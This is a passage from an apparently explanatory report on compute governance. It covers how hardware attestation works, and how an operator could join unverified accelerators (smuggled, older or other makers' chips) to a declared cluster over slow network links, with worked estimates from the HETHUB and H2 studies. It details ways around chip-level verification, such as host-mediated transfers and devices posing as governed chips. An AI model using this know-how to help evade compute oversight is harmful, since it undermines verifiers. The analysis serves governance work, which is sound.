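# Pooling governed and ungoverned AI chips in one training run

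## Governed chips, ungoverned chips and how they train together

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI training. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). The largest runs use more than 100,000 accelerators at once. These chips are physical and countable, and few companies make them, so several proposals for governing AI focus on them. A chip would give an outside verifier proof of what it is and how its owner has configured it. The verifier could then check how many chips a training run used, or limit the number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main designs.

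Suppose an operator has declared a cluster of 10,000 chips that give such proof, and also owns several thousand chips that nobody has verified. How much faster could the operator train one model by joining the two groups, and could the declared chips block their own use in the joint run? The declared chips are governed, meaning they are subject to a verifier's rules. The others are ungoverned, and the network connection between the two groups is called the boundary link.

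O'Gara and colleagues point out that every accelerator receives its work through a host, the server's ordinary processor and memory, and that data can leave by the same route and reach other chips. They expect this to impose "a performance penalty" on the operator but do not estimate its size. If the penalty cancels nearly everything the extra chips could contribute, a verifier can almost ignore them. If it is small, a verifier can infer little from the number of declared chips about how large a model the operator can train.

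### What attestation proves

An attestation is a signed statement of a device's identity and configuration that an outside party can check. A security module on the chip holds a private cryptographic key, which never leaves the module, and the verifier receives the matching public key in advance. When the verifier requests an attestation, the chip measures its configuration, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs the result with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that this chip produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since, then compares the measurements with the expected values.

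*RFC 9334*, an architecture published by the internet standards body IETF, defines three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to deal with the attester. In one of its examples, a bank's system refuses to transact with another system unless that system is known to be in a good state. This section concerns the same kind of refusal, where both the attester and the relying party are accelerators.

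The checking half of this already exists as a commercial service. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, NVIDIA's version accepts a GPU's report, fetches the reference measurements, validates the signatures, compares the reported measurements with the reference ones and returns a signed result. The results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the versions of the driver and the card's firmware, whether the measurements match, and whether the report contains the right nonce, a new number supplied with each request so that an old report cannot pass for a new one. The service also receives a unique identity for each GPU, according to NVIDIA's *NRAS Introduction*, so a verifier could keep a register of individual chips rather than just models. The boundary link starts at a network card, and several NVIDIA network cards also support attestation, as does its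 newest rack switch, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

Attestation covers only the device that responds, so it cannot show that no other chips exist. A correct firmware version also does not reveal which chips a GPU is exchanging data with. Rules restricting which other chips a chip can exchange data with would be needed in addition, and they are much less mature than attestation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls many of the tools it surveys "hypothetical and speculative".

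### Four kinds of ungoverned chip

"Ungoverned" describes a chip's relation to the verifier. It implies nothing about the quality of the hardware, and often nothing illegal either.

A smuggled chip may be identical to a governed one. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro Computer. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports allegations that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers worth $2.5 billion and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* names the H100, H200 and B200, models that a lawful operator might also declare. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes another case, involving more than $300 million of servers. Chips like these have the hardware to attest, but the owner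 never lets a verifier check them. They are also the easiest to add to a run, since they use the same software as declared chips of the same model.

Older chips may predate any attestation that the verifier accepts. They compute more slowly, usually have less memory, and have slower connections to neighbouring chips. Many operators own them lawfully. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that data centres grow in increments and end up running several generations of chips side by side.

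A third source of ungoverned chips is other makers, such as AMD, Intel or Huawei. These chips may sign statements with their own maker's keys, but this doesn't help a verifier who has no reason to trust those keys. Wang and colleagues list price, short supply and reluctance to depend on one company as ordinary commercial reasons for mixing chips from different makers. The technical obstacle is that each maker supplies its own communication library, the software chips use to exchange data, and NVIDIA's library cannot work with AMD's.

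"Emulated" chips can mean two unrelated things. In one sense, compatibility software translates programs written for one maker's chip so that they run on another's. The chip underneath does real arithmetic, though translation may slow it, so an estimate of training speed should count it as another maker's chip. In the other sense, a device poses as a governed chip and answers the verifier in that chip's name. This adds no computing power, but it could defeat the refusal, since governed chips might accept the impostor as a peer. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege a physical version of this, in which the defendants staged dummy servers with the company's labels and boxes for inspectors while the real machines were on their way to China. Signatures defend against both kinds of impostor, because signing a fresh nonce requires a private key that is supposed never to leave the genuine chip.

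### One training step

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights in many thousands of small steps.

A step starts with a batch of examples. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the result, the activations, to the next layer. The software then computes the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. If several groups of chips have processed different examples, they now exchange gradients and add them up. The optimizer, the rule that changes the weights, then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

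In ordinary training no chip can start the next step until the update is complete, so the slowest chip or link sets the pace for all the others. Memory is also a constraint, because a chip that trains a whole model must hold the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running records. *BASP* (2026), a paper on dividing long training sequences among chips, points out that for a large model these take up more memory than one device has. Engineers therefore have to divide the model as well as the data.

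### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a model has two layers, each a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, so it has two million weights in all. Each training example is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a batch contains 100 examples. The model trains on two chips, a governed chip A and an ungoverned chip B.

The chips cooperate through collective operations, which are data exchanges that usually involve many chips at once. *In-Network Collective Operations* (Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the common ones with three processors. In an all-reduce, each chip contributes a list of numbers and every chip ends up with the sum. If three chips hold 1, 2 and 3, all of them finish with 6. A reduce-scatter computes the same sums but leaves each chip with only its own share of them. In an all-gather, each chip sends its piece to all the others, so every chip ends up with the full set.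 A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce.

**Data parallelism** gives each chip the whole model and part of the batch. A processes 50 examples and B the other 50. Each computes two million gradients, and one all-reduce at the end of the step combines them. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), a comparative study of these methods, gives the amount of data each chip moves in an all-reduce as 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient list, where N is the number of chips. For two chips, that equals the size of the list, here two million numbers. With more chips, it approaches but never exceeds twice that size, so a larger cluster does not by itself overload each chip's link. If the model is too large to copy onto each chip, a fully sharded variant spreads the weights, gradients and optimizer records over the group. This variant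 replaces the single all-reduce with all-gathers and reduce-scatters, and the chips must also communicate during the passes.

**Pipeline parallelism** places consecutive layers on different chips. A holds the first layer and B the second. A runs all 100 examples through its layer and sends B 100,000 activations; in the backward pass, B returns 100,000 gradients. This requires only a send and a receive between neighbouring chips, with no summing. However, B is idle until A's first results arrive, and A then waits for B's gradients. Engineers shorten the wait by feeding the batch through in small portions. A slower chip can also be given fewer layers.

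**Tensor parallelism** divides the arithmetic inside the layers. Both chips process all 100 examples, but A computes the first 500 of the first layer's 1,000 outputs and B computes the other 500. Each chip then multiplies its 500 numbers by the matching half of the second layer's weights to get a partial total for each final output. Neither chip has the correct outputs until an all-reduce adds the partial totals. The backward pass needs another all-reduce before it can send gradients to any earlier layers.

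*Compass* (2026), a paper on speeding up these exchanges, describes a common variant for the same arrangement of two layers on two GPUs, in which each chip starts with only part of the input. An all-gather therefore precedes the first multiplication, and a reduce-scatter follows the second. In a simple implementation, the chips stop calculating during each exchange. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains two blocks of this shape, and the usual form of tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with 100 layers therefore needs 400 all-reduces for every portion of the batch.

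Real training runs combine the three methods, so an operator has some choice over what crosses the boundary link, though the link's speed limits that choice.

### The links and their speeds

The time it takes to send data over a link depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second once data is flowing. Latency is the delay before the first data arrives, regardless of the message's size. Sending one message takes roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth.

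*Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs, reports measurements that separate latency from bandwidth. On servers with B200 chips, 512 bytes took 2.0 to 4.2 microseconds to travel between chips in one server, and 16.0 to 20.4 microseconds between servers over InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. Raising the size to 64 kibibytes, 128 times as much, added less than 2 microseconds to the bulk transfers between servers, so at these sizes the time is nearly all latency. A gigabyte of gradients takes 20 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, and 20 microseconds of latency adds only 0.1% to that. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) reports round trips of about 16 to 24 microseconds between two H100s for messages of up to 128 bytes.

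Published bandwidths are easy to misread because makers of links inside a server usually add both directions together and count in gigabytes, while makers of network cards count one direction in gigabits, which are an eighth the size. The table uses gigabytes per second (GB/s) in one direction. The figures for NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, come from NVIDIA, which describes its specifications as preliminary. The figures for the host links and the Rubin generation's network cards come from NVIDIA's account of the Rubin platform. Lockwood, in *PCIe Gen6*, calculates the usable bandwidth of PCIe, the standard slot that connects a chip to its host. The speed of the ConnectX-8 card comes from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The Ethernet figures are converted from the nominal rates.

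| Link | What it connects | GB/s, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Rubin generation | Chips within a rack of 72 | 1,800 |
| NVLink, Blackwell generation (B200) | Chips within a server or a rack of 72 | 900 |
| NVLink, Hopper generation (H100) | Chips within a server of eight | 450 |
| NVLink-C2C, Rubin / Blackwell | Chip and NVIDIA's own host processor | 900 / 450 |
| PCIe Gen6, 16 lanes | Chip and host | 128 (about 118 usable) |
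| RDMA network cards, Rubin generation | Servers; total per chip | 200 |
| RDMA network card, ConnectX-8 | Servers | 100 |
| RDMA network card, ConnectX-7 | Servers | 50 |
| 100-gigabit Ethernet | Servers | 12.5 |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | Servers | 1.25 |

Older chips have slower links to begin with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, lists NVLink at 300 GB/s in each direction on an A100 and 150 GB/s on a V100. Some older servers have no NVLink at all. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured at most 13.2 GB/s, little more than the nominal rate of 100-gigabit Ethernet, between chips connected only by an early version of PCIe.

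RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a network card read and write an accelerator's memory itself, which makes the transfer device-direct. Without RDMA, the transfer is host-mediated, meaning that data goes from the chip to its host's memory, across the network to the other host's memory, and then to the other chip. "Ordinary" Ethernet here means a host-mediated connection in which the hosts' software also handles the network traffic. Many RDMA networks also run over Ethernet, so the difference is not in the cable. Good RDMA cards come close to their rated speed, reaching 49 of a possible 50 GB/s in the B200 tests.

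Accelerators arrive in complete servers, so the chips inside any one server are alike, as Wang and colleagues note. Chips from different makers or generations connect only over the network. The boundary link will therefore normally come from the lower half of the table, which nearly rules out tensor parallelism across it. For a model with activations 8,192 numbers wide, processing 6,000 tokens (the fragments of text it reads) at two bytes per number, each exchange involves about 100 megabytes. Over Blackwell's NVLink, one exchange takes a ninth of a millisecond and 400 take about 0.04 seconds. Over 100-gigabit Ethernet, 400 take 3.2 seconds before any latency, and the chips can do little useful work meanwhile. An operator would keep tensor parallelism within each server and send either gradients (data parallelism) or the activations between two stages (pipeline parallelism) across the boundary.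 Whether a slow link is good enough for those depends on how much data must cross it.

### Measuring what the extra chips add

Mixing efficiency is the throughput of the mixed cluster divided by the sum of what each group of chips reaches alone. For example:

Training separately, the governed chips process 100,000 tokens per second and the ungoverned chips process 50,000, for a total of 150,000. When the two groups are joined in one training run, they process 120,000 tokens per second, so the mixing efficiency is 120,000 ÷ 150,000, or 80 per cent.

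At 80 per cent efficiency, the mixed cluster trains only 20 per cent faster than the governed chips alone, although the ungoverned chips could have added 50 per cent. Below 67 per cent (100,000 ÷ 150,000), the operator would train faster without the ungoverned chips. This break-even point rises as the ungoverned group shrinks. If the ungoverned chips could add only a tenth to the governed group's speed, the mixed cluster would have to exceed 91 per cent efficiency to gain anything from them. A verifier can therefore learn little from a published efficiency without knowing the relative size of the two groups.

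The ratio also depends on each group being able to train the same model alone. If the ungoverned chips have too little memory for that, someone has to estimate their share of the denominator. Tokens per second is also an imperfect measure of how fast the model learns. If the operator uses the extra chips to process larger batches, then past a certain batch size each additional example improves the model less, which *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* describes as diminishing returns. The operator then gains less than the rise in throughput suggests.

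## HETHUB: two makers' chips joined by ordinary Ethernet

In 2024 the Chinese company Infinigence AI and several partner institutions trained one language model on accelerators of two different makes. *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 768 accelerators, 128 from AMD and 640 of a type it calls only "GPU-accelerator A". Within each of these two groups, 200 Gb/s InfiniBand connected the accelerators. A 25 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the groups to each other and delivered 18 to 20 Gb/s in practice. The mixed cluster reached about 92% of the combined speed of the two groups working separately, though it is not certain that this run used the Ethernet link.

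The company's reasons were commercial. Shine's *Chinese AI firm to raise 500m yuan in latest financing round* reports that Chinese organisations often struggle to buy enough NVIDIA cards, and that in July 2024 Infinigence presented a platform in Shanghai for combining AMD, Huawei and NVIDIA chips. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the company launched a thousand-card platform for training on mixed chips within its first year.

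### How the system divides the work

The makers' communication libraries are incompatible, so the engineers built two routes between the groups: a host-mediated one, which can use Ethernet, and a device-direct one over InfiniBand. The direct route is faster but requires every maker to adapt its software to a common protocol. Xu and colleagues offer the host-mediated route, which doesn't require this, so that a new type of chip can join quickly and at low cost. Later libraries, including HetCCL, speed up such transfers.

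The host-mediated route is the bigger problem for governance of the two, because the copy from chip to host looks the same as in any other training run and does not show where the host will send the data next.

The AMD chips were about twice as fast as the unnamed ones, so HETHUB gives them more of the model's layers. To choose a division, its software first measures how fast each type of chip runs the layers on a small cluster. It then simulates many possible divisions and picks the one with the shortest predicted training time. Every division uses tensor parallelism inside a server, data parallelism among servers of the same kind, and pipeline parallelism between the two kinds, so only pipeline traffic crosses the link between them.

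Most of the figures below concern Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, which Xu and colleagues divided into 12 pipeline stages. The cluster had 96 servers with eight chips each. Sixteen servers had AMD chips and 80 had the unnamed type. These counts fit eight parallel pipelines of 12 servers each, two with AMD chips and ten with the other type. Xu and colleagues do not spell out the arrangement, so any calculation here that relies on it is only illustrative.

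### What crosses a pipeline boundary

For each token, a layer passes the next layer a number of activations equal to the model's hidden size, which is 8,192 for Llama 2 70B. At two bytes each, that is 16,384 bytes per token. The forward pass sends that much across the boundary, and the backward pass returns a gradient of the same size. Xu and colleagues calculate the size of a message the same way, as sequences × tokens per sequence × hidden size × 2 bytes. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a very large model can send fairly little data across the boundary.

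To turn this into a speed, we need the number of tokens the cluster processes per second. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 70 billion weights that makes 420 billion operations per token. In the mixed cluster each chip averaged 51.11 trillion operations per second (51.11 TFLOP/s), so:

768 × 51.11 trillion ÷ 420 billion ≈ 93,500 tokens per second

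93,500 × 16,384 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 12 Gb/s in each direction

The Ethernet link delivered 18 to 20 Gb/s, so one link could carry all the traffic between the two groups with about a third of its capacity unused.

The result depends on several assumptions. If the chips exchanged 32-bit values, the traffic would double to about 25 Gb/s, too much for one link. The total would also double if the AMD chips held layers in the middle of the model, because there would be two boundaries. The count of six operations may also be too low. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) uses a count of eight, because its software repeats the forward pass to save memory. HETHUB builds on the same software, and if its figures include the repeated pass, the cluster processed fewer tokens and needed only about 9 Gb/s.

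Duplicate sends matter more. Under tensor parallelism, all eight chips in a server have identical activations at the end of a layer. In a simple implementation, each chip sends a full copy to its counterpart in the next server, so the same data crosses eight times. Narayanan and colleagues instead have each chip send one eighth of the data, and the receiving chips reassemble it over NVLink. This raised throughput by up to 11% on a model with 175 billion weights. Without this change, HETHUB's boundary would carry about 98 Gb/s. That could still fit if each of the eight pipelines had its own 25 Gb/s link, since each link would carry about 12 Gb/s.

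Boundary traffic grows in proportion to the cluster's speed. It falls as the model gets larger, because the number of weights rises roughly with the square of the hidden size, while the data per token rises in proportion to the hidden size. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) simulates training Llama 3 405B with settings that imply 8,192 GPUs at 500 TFLOP/s each. Such a cluster is about 100 times as fast as HETHUB's, but by the same arithmetic, a pipeline boundary in it would carry only 36 times as much traffic, about 440 Gb/s.

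### The same model divided in other ways

If the operator used data parallelism across the boundary instead, each step would send 140 GB of gradients in each direction at two bytes per weight, whatever the batch size. Pipeline traffic grows with the batch and reaches the same amount when the number of tokens in the batch equals the number of weights divided by the hidden size, which is about 8.5 million tokens for Llama 2 70B. The pipeline moves less data only when the batch is smaller than that.

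Based on figures from Chen and colleagues, the crossover is 1.8 million tokens for Mistral 7B, 6.4 million for Qwen2.5 32B, 24.8 million for Llama 3 405B and 95.6 million for DeepSeek V3. Their simulation of Llama 3 uses batches of about 17 million tokens, which is below that model's crossover. DeepSeek V3's crossover is so high because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses only some of its weights for each token, but data parallelism must still exchange the gradients of all of them.

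Tensor parallelism sends far more data because it needs four all-reduces per layer. According to the formula in Narayanan and colleagues, splitting every layer between two parties makes each of them send four times the activations per layer, which over 80 layers is 320 times the pipeline's traffic in each direction. This figure already assumes that each group adds up its own partial totals first, so that only one list per exchange has to cross.

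The table compares the three methods for a batch of four million tokens, which HETHUB's cluster would process in about 43 seconds. The figures are totals for the whole boundary.

| Method used across the boundary | Data each way per step | Average rate over the step | When the data crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | 66 GB | 12 Gb/s | Throughout the step |
| Data parallelism | 140 GB | 26 Gb/s | Mostly at the end |
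| Tensor parallelism | 21,000 GB | 3,900 Gb/s | Four times per layer |

The average understates the load from data parallelism, because most of its traffic comes in one burst. A layer's gradient is final only after the last portion of the batch has passed back through that layer. The chips can send the last layers' gradients while still working on the earlier layers, but this overlap is short. At 19 Gb/s, a single link would need 59 seconds to send 140 GB, longer than the 43 seconds of computing, so the mixed cluster would train more slowly than the unnamed chips alone. If each of the 16 AMD servers had its own link, the exchange would take about four seconds.

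The same contrast appears in a cluster with only one kind of chip. When Narayanan and colleagues trained a model with a trillion weights on 3,072 GPUs, the network carried an effective 892 GB/s between pipeline stages and 12,900 GB/s for data-parallel exchanges, 14 times as much.

*Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025) counts two data-parallel exchanges averaging 4.4 GB, eight pipeline exchanges and 350 tensor-parallel exchanges in one training step of Llama 2 70B on 2,048 GPUs. It gives the size of each pipeline and tensor-parallel exchange as 67 kilobytes, but the unit looks wrong, since a sequence of 4,096 tokens at this hidden size takes 67 megabytes. The 4.4 GB figure matches what each of 64 chips would hold if gradients took four bytes per weight. At that precision, the data-parallel traffic in the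 table would double to 280 GB, and the crossover would rise to about 17 million tokens.

### When latency matters

Chips can still end up waiting for data even when there is enough bandwidth. The effect of a delay depends on whether the receiving chip has other work to do until the data arrives.

In a pipeline it usually does, because both sides can work on other microbatches (small portions of the batch) while one is crossing the boundary. Suppose HETHUB ran eight pipelines and each microbatch was one sequence of 4,096 tokens. Each server would then spend about 350 milliseconds per microbatch, roughly a third of it on the forward pass. Sending the activations at 19 Gb/s would take 28 milliseconds. Each copy between chip and host would add only about 5 milliseconds, even over the early PCIe connection mentioned in the previous section, which runs at 13.2 GB/s. Network latency inside a data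 centre is tens of microseconds, which is negligible.

Tensor parallelism can't hide latency this way, because the next calculation needs the result of the exchange. With 320 exchanges per microbatch, a latency of 20 microseconds adds about 6 milliseconds, which is tolerable. A latency of one millisecond adds 320 milliseconds and nearly doubles the time per microbatch. Latency hardly affects data parallelism, because it exchanges data so rarely.

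Small delays can add up even in a pipeline. HETHUB uses a common schedule called 1F1B ("one forward, one backward"), in which each stage alternates between the forward pass of one microbatch and the backward pass of another. The order is fixed, so if the next item is late, the stage waits, even if it could have started something else. Chen and colleagues show that the number of these waits can grow with the number of microbatches, so a small delay can recur throughout the step.

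Chen and colleagues tested this by adding artificial delays between two groups of identical NVIDIA chips. The model had layers the size of Llama 3 70B's, and the forward pass of one microbatch took 38 milliseconds per stage. 1F1B took 0.151 seconds per microbatch without any delay, and 0.242 seconds with 76 milliseconds of latency and a short transfer time. They then changed the order of the work, doubled the memory available for stored activations and used a larger batch, so that the chips could start more microbatches before the first results came back. This cut the time to 0.115 seconds, close to the 0.108 they reached with the same resources and no delay.

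Low bandwidth was harder to overcome than latency. When the transfer took 76 milliseconds and latency was small, the best schedule still needed 144 milliseconds, a third more than without delays. A high-latency link can carry many messages at once, but on a low-bandwidth link each message has to wait until the previous one has left.

The simulation of Llama 3 405B led to the same conclusion. Latencies between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage spent about 109 milliseconds on a forward pass. Bandwidth made a large difference. At 4 GB/s, pipeline parallelism across the boundary was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. At 64 GB/s, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site. By the arithmetic above, the boundary needs about 55 GB/s, so a 64 GB/s link would be nearly full. The comparison with data parallelism somewhat favors the pipeline,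 because Chen and colleagues assume that none of the gradient exchange overlaps with computing.

So a verifier should not assume that the ungoverned chips have to be in the same building. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Chen and colleagues cite commercial equipment that links sites up to 40 kilometres apart at 200 Gb/s per port, with at most 200 microseconds of latency. Ordinary cloud connections carry much less, about 11 Gb/s within one region and 1.4 to 5 Gb/s between regions. Over longer distances, bandwidth is likely to become a problem before latency does.

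### What the experiment measured

For Llama 2 70B, Xu and colleagues report 93.81 TFLOP/s per chip on the AMD cluster, 48.08 on the cluster of unnamed chips and 51.11 on the mixed cluster. The average of the first two figures, weighted by the number of chips in each group, is 55.70. The mixed cluster reached 91.75% of that average, which is its mixing efficiency as defined in the previous section.

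The baseline is somewhat uncertain. The AMD cluster had only 160 chips, and speed per chip can change with cluster size. Xu and colleagues write that the mixed cluster reached 100.96% of the throughput of 768 unnamed chips, but the per-chip speeds of 51.11 and 48.08 TFLOP/s give a figure of 106%. They do not explain the difference. If both comparisons refer to the same mixed run, the unnamed chips reached 50.6 TFLOP/s at full scale and the mixing efficiency was nearer 88%.

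The abstract gives a higher figure, 97.49% of the theoretical maximum, right after describing the 768-chip cluster. But the body of the paper reports that figure for a different experiment, on 120 servers that combined AMD chips with another unnamed type, "C". A two-server test with NVIDIA chips and type A reached 97.54%, and one with AMD chips and a type "B" reached 93.05%.

These percentages also differ slightly in that they compare utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. NVIDIA's chips reached 56.4% alone, and type A reached 45.3%. Xu and colleagues take the plain average, 50.85%, as the maximum for the pair, and the mixed servers reached 49.6%. A plain average is correct only if both chips have the same peak speed. If the NVIDIA chip's peak were twice the other's, the maximum would be 52.7%, and the mixed servers would have reached only 94% of it. The 91.75%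 figure is safer because it compares actual throughput.

It is less clear which link produced the 8% loss. Xu and colleagues first say that 25 Gb/s Ethernet connected unlike servers, but later also list a 200 Gb/s InfiniBand link between the AMD servers and the unnamed ones, which delivered 160 to 180 Gb/s. They do not state which link each result used. Tests by Chen and colleagues offer only a rough check, because the chips and the number of stages differed. If each pipeline had its own Ethernet link and sent no duplicates, a transfer would take about a quarter as long as a forward pass. With delays of about that size, 1F1B took 11% longer in their tests. If all eight chips sent full copies over Ethernet, a transfer would take nearly twice as long as a forward pass, and a similar delay made 1F1B 60% slower. HETHUB's 8% loss is therefore plausible over InfiniBand, or over Ethernet without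 duplicates, but hard to reconcile with duplicate sends over Ethernet. *H2*, a 2025 study covered in the next section, tested slower transfers at a larger scale.

Some of the loss probably comes from how the layers are divided rather than from the link. Each stage must hold a whole number of layers, so the split between fast and slow chips can rarely be exact. With two stages on AMD chips and ten on the unnamed chips, a perfect balance would put 11.2 layers on each AMD stage and 5.75 on each of the others. The nearest workable division is 10 and 6. The unnamed chips then take longer to finish their stages than the AMD chips do, so the cluster can reach at most 96% of the combined speed.

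An equal division would be much worse, since the AMD chips would spend about half their time waiting. Xu and colleagues timed both divisions on the 768-chip cluster. An iteration took 507.3 milliseconds with equal stages and 412.49 with unequal ones, a saving of 19%. These times are useful only for comparison with each other, because at 93,500 tokens per second, 412 milliseconds is enough for fewer than 40,000 tokens, far less than a normal training batch.

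The experiment also does not show whether the mixed cluster trains an equally good model. Xu and colleagues identify differences in arithmetic between makers' chips as a problem for accuracy, but they address only communication and the division of work, and their results are about speed.

The value of a 92% mixing efficiency to an operator depends on which group is governed. If the 640 unnamed chips were the declared ones, adding the 128 AMD chips would make training 28% faster, compared with 39% if mixing caused no loss. The AMD chips would add only about 70% of the speed they reach alone, because the loss across both groups is subtracted from their contribution. If the 128 AMD chips were the declared ones, the operator would train 3.3 times as fast as those chips could alone.

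## H2: one model trained on four makers' chips

Each HETHUB test combined two kinds of chip. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, trained a model with 100 billion weights on up to four kinds at once, from unnamed makers. Mixing efficiency ranged from 77% to well over 100%. Most of that range is due to memory and batch size, and little to the network.

The table shows how each kind of chip performed without the others. Each group had 256 chips and processed batches of two million tokens.

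| Chip | Peak speed relative to an NVIDIA A100 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip | Measure needed to save memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 | 96 GB | 136.9 | None |
| B | 0.5 to 1 | 64 GB | 143.7 | Recomputation |
| C | Below 0.5 | 32 GB | 46.2 | Recomputation |
| D | 1.5 to 2 | 32 GB | 99.5 | Storing data in host memory |

With recomputation, a chip discards most of its activations after the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. This saves memory but adds roughly one forward pass of computation. Chip D has by far the highest peak speed, but it trained more slowly than A or B because it was so short of memory.

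### Who gets which layers

H2 divides the work much as HETHUB does. Each pipeline stage uses one kind of chip, so different kinds exchange only pipeline traffic. Tang and colleagues chose this design because a fast all-reduce across several makers' chips would need new software for every combination.

H2 puts the chips with the most memory in the earliest pipeline stages. In the 1F1B schedule, the first stage starts several microbatches before any gradient comes back, and it has to keep each microbatch's activations until its gradient arrives. In a pipeline with four stages, the first stage holds activations for up to four microbatches and the last stage for only one.

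Different kinds of chip can also receive different numbers of layers, split each layer among different numbers of chips, and switch recomputation on or off separately. To choose among these options, the software measures how long each chip takes per layer and then estimates the time for one training step, T:

T = the largest value, over all stages i, of: b × Cᵢ + Uᵢ + α × (the sum of C over all the other stages)

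- b is the number of microbatches that each pipeline processes per step.
- Cᵢ is the time stage i needs for one microbatch. It equals the number of layers in the stage multiplied by the time per layer, which includes the forward pass, the backward pass and any recomputation.
- Uᵢ is the time stage i needs to update its weights, plus any part of the gradient exchange that the chips could not overlap with the backward pass.
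- The last term is the time a stage spends idle while the pipeline fills at the start of a step and empties at the end. α is 1 for the 1F1B schedule and 0 for schedules that avoid this idle time.

The software picks the division with the smallest T that fits in every chip's memory. For 1,408 chips of two kinds, the search took about 12 seconds in a single-threaded Python script. An operator who has the measurements therefore needs little skill to find a good division.

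The formula has no term for sending activations from one stage to the next. Tang and colleagues assume that the chips can do nearly all of this while they compute.

### A two-chip example

Suppose a model has 12 layers. For each microbatch, chip A needs 10 milliseconds per layer and chip B needs 20. Each step has 32 microbatches, and the update time is negligible.

With six layers each, A takes 60 milliseconds per microbatch and B takes 120. B is the bottleneck, so the step takes 32 × 120 + 60 = 3,900 milliseconds. A alone would take 3,840, so adding B makes training slightly slower.

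With eight layers on A and four on B, each chip takes 80 milliseconds per microbatch. The step takes 32 × 80 + 80 = 2,640 milliseconds. B alone would need 7,680 milliseconds, and the two together would need 2,560 if combining them wasted no time. The mixing efficiency is therefore 2,560 / 2,640, or 97%.

A smaller batch lowers efficiency because the pipeline still has to fill and empty once per step. With eight microbatches, the step takes 720 milliseconds instead of the ideal 640, which is 89% efficiency.

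Memory limits can raise the mixing efficiency above 100%. Suppose B can train the whole model alone only with recomputation, which adds a third to its time per layer and raises its solo step time from 7,680 to 10,240 milliseconds. In the joint run, B holds only four layers and doesn't need recomputation, so a step still takes 2,640 milliseconds. The two chips' separate speeds now add up to one step every 2,793 milliseconds. The mixing efficiency is 106% only because this baseline is slower than before.

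Memory limits can also prevent an even division of the workload. *MemX* (2026), a paper on training with different makers' chips, describes dividing 32 layers between two chips, X and Y. X's specified speed is only 17% higher than Y's, but it trains about 1.9 times as fast, so an even workload would put 21 layers on X and 11 on Y. But X has half as much memory as Y and can hold only eight layers. With the other 24 on Y, each microbatch would take more than twice as long as with an even workload. A verifier who estimated this pair's speed from the makers' specifications would get both the speed ratio and the feasible division wrong.

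### Above and below 100%

H2's main results follow the same pattern. The last column multiplies the reported efficiencies by the combined separate speeds of the groups.

| Chips | Tokens per batch | Mixing efficiency | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (768 in total) | 2 million | 89.56% | 75,000 |
| A, B and C (768 in total) | 6 million | 109.03% | 91,000 |
| A, B, C and D (1,024 in total) | 2 million | 77.45% | 85,000 |
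| A, B, C and D (1,024 in total) | 8 million | 104.29% | 114,000 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the values above 100% to memory. When B chips trained the model alone, they needed either recomputation or each layer divided among at least eight chips, and both slow training. In a joint run with A, the A chips handled the early stages, where most of the activations accumulate, so the B chips could run without recomputation and with each layer divided among fewer chips.

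The size of the effect is plausible. Recomputation raises the work from six arithmetic operations per weight per token to eight, by the count used for HETHUB, so turning it off could make a chip up to a third faster. If B and C both gained that much, the three-chip cluster could reach 119% before any losses. It reached 109%.

The best result in the abstract is 16.37% above the baseline. By elimination, it must come from one of the runs that combined only A and B chips, the pair in the explanation above. A verifier who rated the B chips by speed alone would underestimate how much they add to a cluster that combines them with A chips.

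This does not happen in general, because a group that already has enough memory has no recomputation to turn off, so mixing can only slow it down. The result also depends on how well the engineers tuned each baseline. Tang and colleagues measured the baselines on 256 chips and applied the same speed per chip to groups of up to 2,048. If a different arrangement would make the larger groups faster per chip, the true mixing efficiency would be lower.

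### The effect of batch size

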